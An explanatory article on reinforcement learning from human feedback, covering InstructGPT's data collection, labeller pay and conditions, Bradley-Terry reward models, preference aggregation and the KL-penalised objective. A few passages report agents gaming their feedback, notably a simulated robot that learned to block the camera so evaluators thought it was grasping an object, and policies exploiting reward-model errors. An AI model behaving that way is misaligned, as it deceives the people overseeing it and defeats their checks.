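# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in chat models: training on human preferences, and evaluating with people and automated judges

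## Background: why chat models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For a chat model such as ChatGPT, people read two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Developers then use the same kind of judgement to check whether the training worked.

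### What predicting text teaches

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In the first phase of training, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and is adjusted slightly at each step to give the actual next token a higher probability. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Learning some chemistry and history helps the network complete sentences about those subjects. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares a pretrained model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine, and notes that predicting text accurately includes producing realistic conversations between people.

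A model trained only to continue web text may not answer a question, because the text after a question on the web may be another question. In early 2022 OpenAI published an example in which the prompt asked for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The Decoder, a technology news site, printed the outputs of two models. GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old" and then added similar requests about relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after RLHF, replied that people had travelled to the moon, photographed what was there and sent the pictures home for everyone to see. GPT-3's list was a reasonable continuation, since web pages can contain lists of similar exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*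 (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random web page.

Pretrained models often contain the knowledge needed to answer a question but don't produce a focused answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly starts with George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

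Examples like these somewhat overstate the chat model's advantage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, warns that its samples understate GPT-3's ability because the model wasn't first prompted to answer questions. A few worked examples at the start of the prompt improve GPT-3's answers considerably, but ordinary users don't write worked examples and shouldn't need to.

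Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Here, a model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its users and designers intend, though "alignment" is also used much more broadly, including in discussions of AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI distinguishes its own intention, to produce a safe and useful tool, from the user's, to get a helpful output for a given input. Many intentions also go unstated. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a report does not add that the summary should contain no invented facts.

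### Why comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more likely. This works well when someone can write down how to calculate the reward, as with the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define success using the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Even a simple movement can be hard to specify. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip. It worked, but the flip was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person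 under an hour.

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, let alone for a good reply to an arbitrary request. Researchers on automatic summarisation had long used ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes the repeated criticism that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgements of quality.

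Developers also train models to imitate good replies written by people, but this has limits. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation does not distinguish between an important error, such as a made-up fact, and an unimportant one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the weak examples along with the good ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it is hard for a system that learns from demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator, and that someone must be able to give a good demonstration. Many people who could not write a clear explanation of inflation can tell which of two explanations is clearer.

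Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave them more consistently, but those people were judging video clips of simulated robots and games. For text, the summarisation results offer some indirect support for the idea that comparing is easier. Stiennon and colleagues trained two models on comparisons, and labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, after adjustment for length. So people could recognise summaries better than the ones people had supplied, and training could produce them. The references were a modest bar, though, because they came from Reddit users summing up their own posts.

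Judges also fail to tell good behavior from bad when they cannot see what matters. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera. The human evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object.

### The three steps

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Labellers, the people a developer pays to write, compare or rate replies, write good answers to a range of prompts. The pretrained model then trains on these examples with the same next-token objective as before. Because every example now consists of a request and a helpful reply, the model becomes likely to continue a request with a helpful reply. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), the trainers wrote both sides of entire conversations, with suggestions from a model.

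Next, the developer builds a reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several replies to one prompt, and labellers indicate which they prefer. Each judgement of which of two replies is better is called a comparison. The developer takes a copy of the language model, replaces the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and trains it until the preferred replies tend to get the higher number. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read, which matters because reinforcement learning involves far more attempts than anyone could pay people to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward model cut human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand.

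The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates replies to prompts that have no human-written answers. The reward model scores each complete reply, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert writes that this teaches the model what a better response looks like and what to avoid, whereas imitation teaches it one specific response. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's replies and repeat the process. Nothing in this process checks facts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning among the reasons the model's plausible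 but wrong answers were hard to fix.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than chat models. Researchers were training agents on human feedback in the 2000s, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern version to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours. The name RLHF came later than the method. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper people now usually cite as the starting point of RLHF, called their work preference-based reinforcement learning.

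They made the idea practical for large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human judgements beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated judgements. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies continued indefinitely. The three-step cycle repeats because judgements of early behaviour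 were not reliable for training later behaviour.

OpenAI researchers first applied the approach to language models in 2019, but their labellers approved of summaries that the researchers themselves thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by supervising labellers more closely and training larger models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. On this one narrow task, training on preferences improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

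In January 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Labellers preferred even its smallest version to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The example of the 2006 president fits this view, since the model had learned the fact but didn't tend to answer the question.

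ChatGPT followed in November 2022, with the same methods applied to conversations, and made RLHF famous. For a while, people used the term loosely for all of post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining. RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training.

### Two uses of the same judgement

These projects all used human judgement both to train their models and to evaluate them. The main metric for InstructGPT was its win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred its reply to a baseline model's. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training, but the evaluation relied on the same kind of judgement as the training.

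Training on human preferences can tolerate a fair amount of carelessness from the people judging. Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Evaluation, however, has to support a claim that one model is better than another, so it matters who judged, what they were asked to look for, and whether other people would have chosen the same way. Ouyang and colleagues changed the criteria between the two. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because the researchers cared about these most. The win rate therefore measured something slightly different from what the model was trained on.

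If a model learns to please a group of people and the same people then grade it, a good grade may reflect only their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this with a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence against overfitting to particular individuals, but no evidence against a taste that both groups share. The most likely example is a preference for length. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons produced longer summaries than their imitation-trained models did, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage. The longer summaries may have been better, since they can cover more of the post. But if labellers favour length for its own sake, that preference enters the reward model during training and then raises the win rate in the test, where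 it counts as an improvement.

In human evaluation, people compare or rate a chat model's replies. In automated evaluation, a program does this. The program may be a formula such as ROUGE, a check against known answers, or an automated judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score replies. Automated evaluations are easy to repeat, but for open-ended replies their value depends on how closely they match the judgments people would have made. Hybrid evaluation combines human and automated evaluation by a stated rule. For example, an automated judge might score thousands of replies while people label a small sample, and evaluators then use the judge's errors on that sample to correct the overall estimate.

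Running automatic and human evaluations side by side is useful, but it doesn't provide a rule for combining their results. Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity on the same 1,729 prompts with both Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, and human labellers. InstructGPT scored as less toxic than GPT-3 on both measures when the prompt asked for respectful output, and on neither when it didn't. The researchers reported the two sets of results separately and didn't need to combine them, because they agreed.

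## How preference judgements are collected and what they cost

Lambert calls the collection of preference judgements one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and companies publish little about how they do it. InstructGPT is a common reference because Ouyang and colleagues described their prompts, labellers, labelling interface and instructions.

### From a prompt to a set of comparisons

OpenAI wanted to train on its customers' prompts, but customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some matched uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on this material and let customers try it on a web page. It repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed.

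The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer so that a heavy user couldn't dominate, and filtered personal information out of the training set. This left roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

| Training step | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | What labellers did with each prompt |
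|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote a reply |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first figure overstates the variety of the labellers' prompts because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by swapping its worked examples.

For each reward-model prompt, OpenAI's models generated four to nine replies. Most came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The labeller saw one reply at a time, scored its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. The labeller then saw all the replies together on a second screen and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI's published screenshot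 shows five summaries of an article about parrots that describe quite different findings, so a careful labeller would have to go back to the article to rank them on accuracy.

Each ranking then becomes a set of binary labels, one for each pair of replies, with the higher-ranked reply marked as the winner. A ranking of K replies gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. The labelling screen encouraged ties between replies of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs from training. Before the ties were dropped, 33,207 prompts would have given roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

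These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements. A labeller who misreads one reply in a ranking of nine can get eight comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so they trained on each prompt's pairs together.

### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. The researchers tested whether candidates agreed with them on which passages were sensitive and how to rank replies, and whether candidates wrote good replies to delicate prompts. The rough pass mark for agreement was 75%. The researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

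This kind of screening helps find careful people, but it also selects for people who share the researchers' taste. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than human values in general. In a voluntary survey that 19 labellers answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

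Labellers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reply they preferred could depend on which rule they were following. If someone asked for dangerous instructions, a labeller following the training rule would favour the reply that complied well, while one following the evaluation rule would usually favour a refusal. The researchers put helpfulness first in training because they had not settled when a model should refuse. Applications differ in how much risk is acceptable, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing harmless requests too.

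Even in the evaluation, the order had exceptions. Labellers were to choose a reply that was much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project. At first, labellers marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text.

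### Rankings, ratings and buttons

Developers can ask labellers for a relative judgement, such as a ranking, or an absolute one, such as a score from 1 to 5 for a single reply. Lambert reports that the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as extra information. One difficulty with ratings is that a strict labeller's 3 may mean the same as a generous labeller's 4. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt with one that scored lower.

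Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred reply is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. In Anthropic's early chat research, labellers held a conversation with the model and compared two possible replies on an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. For the reward model, Anthropic kept only which reply was preferred, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

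Chat products also collect judgements from their users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost little to collect, and the person clicking knows what they wanted. But each rating covers only one reply, with no alternative to compare it with, and training on these ratings directly requires an algorithm designed for them. The people who click may also not be typical users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked which they prefer, which gives a direct comparison. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the two replies are so similar in content that OpenAI would learn very little from the choice. Depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or use them only to compare models.

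A paid labeller has instructions and time to check facts, but has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt meant. That person isn't obviously a better judge. Lambert says John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether different people should write the prompt and judge the replies, since prompt writers may reward a model for agreeing with them. But separating the two jobs makes long conversations difficult to collect, because someone has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue.

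### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model has to score the replies that the current policy writes. Suppose an early version of the policy often invents references, and labellers mark those replies down. The reward model learns to give such replies low scores. Once the policy stops inventing references, its replies differ mainly in other ways, such as clarity, and the old comparisons contain little information about those.

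Developers therefore try to collect "on-policy" comparisons, which compare replies from the model being trained. Lambert explains that in practice the term usually covers replies from the current family of models, not only the latest version. Example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't go out of date in the same way, since developers use them on a pretrained model that hasn't yet learned to chat.

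Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. He cites one study of reward models and the repeated rounds of data collection used for early versions of Claude and for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. But repeated rounds also produce more data, so their success doesn't show how much it matters that the data is on-policy.

Comparisons of other models' replies can be useful. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 10,000 comparisons from the public dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). All three improved, although none of the replies came from their own model families. Some of the gain may have come from imitation, because the models first had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. The models were also small and had plenty to learn from others, so the result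 may not apply to a company improving one of the strongest models available.

### What a comparison costs

The need for fresh replies makes buying comparisons rushed. In Lambert's example of a small contract, a developer pays a vendor about $500,000 and receives weekly batches for six weeks. The two sides spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the developer discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The developer hopes that the data will be visibly improving the model by week four or five. A team that cannot train on each batch as it arrives may spend the last weeks buying comparisons of replies from a model it has little confidence in.

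Postponing the work is not easy, because vendors book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they owed only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

For individual judgements, the published prices vary widely:

- Lambert, in November 2026, puts a piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.
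- Banerjee and colleagues, also in November 2026, estimate $1.30 to $1.55. They divided a 2022 project's crdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. This covers labour only.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to train reward models, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week over about nine months.

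Some of the variation in price comes from the unit being priced. Ranking nine replies is one task for the labeller but gives the reward model 36 comparisons, so the price per comparison can be very low. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from time and wages. The Skywork annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Five minutes of work costs $1.25 at $15 an hour, about $7 at $86 an hour and about $33 at $400 an hour, excluding the vendor's margin and the cost of a second opinion.

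The lowest of those three wages is the median in a 2025 survey of American data workers. The middle one is the average that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claimed on its website in January, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's advertisements at the time ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

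The expert rates are an imperfect guide to the price of a comparison, because experts now do much more than choose between two replies. Fortune describes Mercor's contractors grading tasks such as drafting a legal brief with rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria.

High hourly rates don't necessarily mean high earnings. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each. If the average rate were still $86 an hour, as it was in January, each contractor would be working about an hour and a half a day on average.

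### Working conditions

The $15 median hourly pay comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and TechEquity, 2025), which combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, which comes to about $22,600 a year at $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

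The survey also raises concerns about label quality. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought the time was often too short to do the work accurately. The sample is small and includes people who rate search results, and the union has an interest in the findings. Still, labellers who lack time to check a reply's facts have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

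Better-paid work can be just as unpredictable. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer identified as Katya. Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and managers referred to the company whose model they were training only as "the client". The project paused without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced it was over. Her next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting.

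Contractors in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier, another platform for this work, mostly did not pay them for training and meetings (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*). A developer who buys labels through such a platform may be relying on people with a financial reason to rush through the instructions.

OpenAI's labellers were much more positive in 2022. Of the 19 who answered a satisfaction survey, 17 agreed their pay was fair, and all 19 said the instructions were clear. Researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. But fewer than half of the contractors replied to the survey, and although it was anonymous, it was run by the people who gave them work.

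### What is public

As of November 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One obstacle is that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. The mix of human and AI-generated preference labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

MultiPref, one of the public datasets available to researchers, has four judgements of each pair of responses, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject. It also records whether each preference was clear or slight and how long the labeller took. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref in its experiments, picking one of the four judgements at random for training to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

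HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip company NVIDIA, comes closest to being a large, documented and current resource. It contains 40,476 samples, and its licence allows commercial use. About 46% are general requests, and the rest cover science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from conversations people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. More than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions took part, through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Wang and colleagues describe the vendors' pay policies but don't give rates. They also publish the full guidelines, which allow web searches but forbid chatbots. How far the dataset falls short of Lambert's standard depends on how strictly one reads "fully open".

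Three to five people rated each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, scores of −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3 reduce to −2, −1 and −1, whose average rounds to −1, so the first reply is preferred. If the three remaining scores are −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to 0. The researchers excluded pairs with a result of 0 from reward-model training.

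They discarded a pair if even the closest three scores were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Discarding these pairs improves the data when someone has been careless, but when the question is subjective it hides the fact that people want different things.

The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's labellers mostly rated one reply "better", while the scores from Translated's labellers clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so the replies were closer in quality. Either way, a larger share of the multilingual pairs score 0 and are excluded from training.

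At $1 to $10 per judgement, buying three to five judgements for every sample in the dataset would cost about $120,000 to $2 million. A developer who uses the public version avoids that expense, but its replies come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, more than two years before the strongest models of late 2026.

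## What RLHF optimises: the reward model and the training objective

Comparisons show only which of two replies a labeller preferred, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply. Developers therefore assume a formula that links scores to choices, and look for the scores that best explain the labellers' choices. They then use a second formula to turn those scores into a training objective for the chat model.

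### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four. In RLHF the reward r is the logarithm of this strength, so it can be any positive or negative number. The formula then becomes

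P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. If reply A has a reward of 1.2 and reply B has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that labellers choose A is 0.73.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older idea in economics. A person perceives each option's true value plus a random error, and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula above gives the exact probability of each choice. The formula therefore assumes that each option has the same true value for everyone, and that labellers disagree only because of random error.

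To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. Each training step raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make. That probability is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B, so the less likely choice changes the model almost three times as much.

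The loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the scores grows, but never reaches zero. A reward model trained repeatedly on the same comparisons can therefore become far too confident about them, and Lambert writes that developers usually train for a single pass through the data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine replies, which gives 36 pairs, counted no more than a ranking of four.

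This loss treats a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to account for the difference by subtracting a margin from the gap before applying σ, using a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, the gap of 1 in the example gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. According to Lambert, no such modification has become standard.

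The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within prompts don't establish whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a legal answer with a score of 1. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example replies averaged 0.

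InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers whose data the researchers held back 69.6% of the time. The small drop is further evidence that training captured mostly shared tastes. But accuracy is an incomplete test of a reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet a chat model trained using the 200-step version performed poorly. One possible reason is that accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, while the chat model's training also depends on how much higher it scores.

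### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model makes strong predictions about pairs that nobody has compared, and real choices don't have to match them. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gap in each pair is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time.

Preferences can even go in circles. A labeller might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. A group can also produce a cycle when each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No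 set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If labellers compare all the pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three replies the same score, and the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either reply in a pair will be preferred.

Some researchers drop the single score for each reply. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which scores two replies together, so that the score for A against B is the negative of the score for B against A. This model can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. However, a reply no longer has a score of its own, so training needs a goal other than maximising that score.

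Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when preferences don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, training with the ordinary loss produces the one whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more, so the scores depend partly on which replies the developer chose to compare.

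They also note that the assumption holds exactly when one source writes all the preferred replies and another, working separately, writes all the rejected ones. Lambert describes two recent open models trained on data like this, with preferred replies from a large Qwen model and rejected replies from a much smaller one. For such data, the correct score measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given reply. Bradley-Terry fits perfectly even though no human preference is involved, so a good fit is weak evidence that the scores capture what people want.

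For a product with many kinds of users, conflicting preferences are probably a more serious problem than cyclic ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that RLHF assumes a single true reward underlies all the labels. When the labels come from people who want different things, fitting a reward model in effect combines their preferences under a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose.

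Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the rule is in effect the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people like blue best. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their pairwise choices predicts that people choose red over blue about 58% of the time, but 60% choose blue. Removing green from the data would give blue the higher score, even though green is nobody's favourite.

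It is debatable whether that outcome is bad, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The comparison with elections is also imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chat model can write an enormous range of replies and changes as developers collect more data. But it also warns that averaging can lose preferences that are rare but important. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested this by training a single reward model on data from two groups with different tastes, in varying proportions. The model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences.

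Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't solve this. If 70% of labellers choose A, they may be split into two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may all be unsure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't distinguish between hidden types of labeller, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine replies, but its loss treats each ranking as a set of separate pairs, so it doesn't use this extra information.

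A more basic objection is that a preference may not reflect a score attached to the reply. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best that could have been done. A person who reads the first half of a solution imagines how it will continue, and may prefer an approach that has achieved nothing yet. Training on this interpretation improved results on mathematics benchmarks and preference datasets. The argument seems strongest for unfinished work. When a labeller compares two complete replies to one prompt, the best possible reply is the same for both, so subtracting its score from each of theirs leaves the difference between them unchanged.

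### The objective and its optimum

Once the reward model is ready, the goal for the policy π is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The average is over the training prompts and the policy's replies to them. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref. It is the average, over the replies y that the policy writes to a prompt x, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log of how many times as likely the policy is as the reference model to write y. It is 0 when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model.

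The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy would do best by giving the single highest-scoring reply every time.

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

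The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To prove this, we can combine both terms of the objective into one average, over the policy's replies, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Since r equals β log exp(r/β), this expression equals −β log(π/(π_ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is π* multiplied by Z(x), so the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The policy does not affect the first term. The KL penalty is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

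Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-reward reply is the least likely. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

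| Policy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always reply 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the best policy still gives the worst reply more than a quarter of the time. Always giving the best reply would score 2.00 − 2.30 = −0.30, below the 0.50 that the reference model scores without any further training. Halving β reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model and raises the best reply's share to 0.66.

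The formula also shows that training cannot make the model write a reply that the reference model would never write, because that reply's probability stays at zero however high its reward. A reply that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward about 13.8β higher to become equally likely. If two replies have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, so in theory the objective has no effect on choices the labellers were indifferent to.

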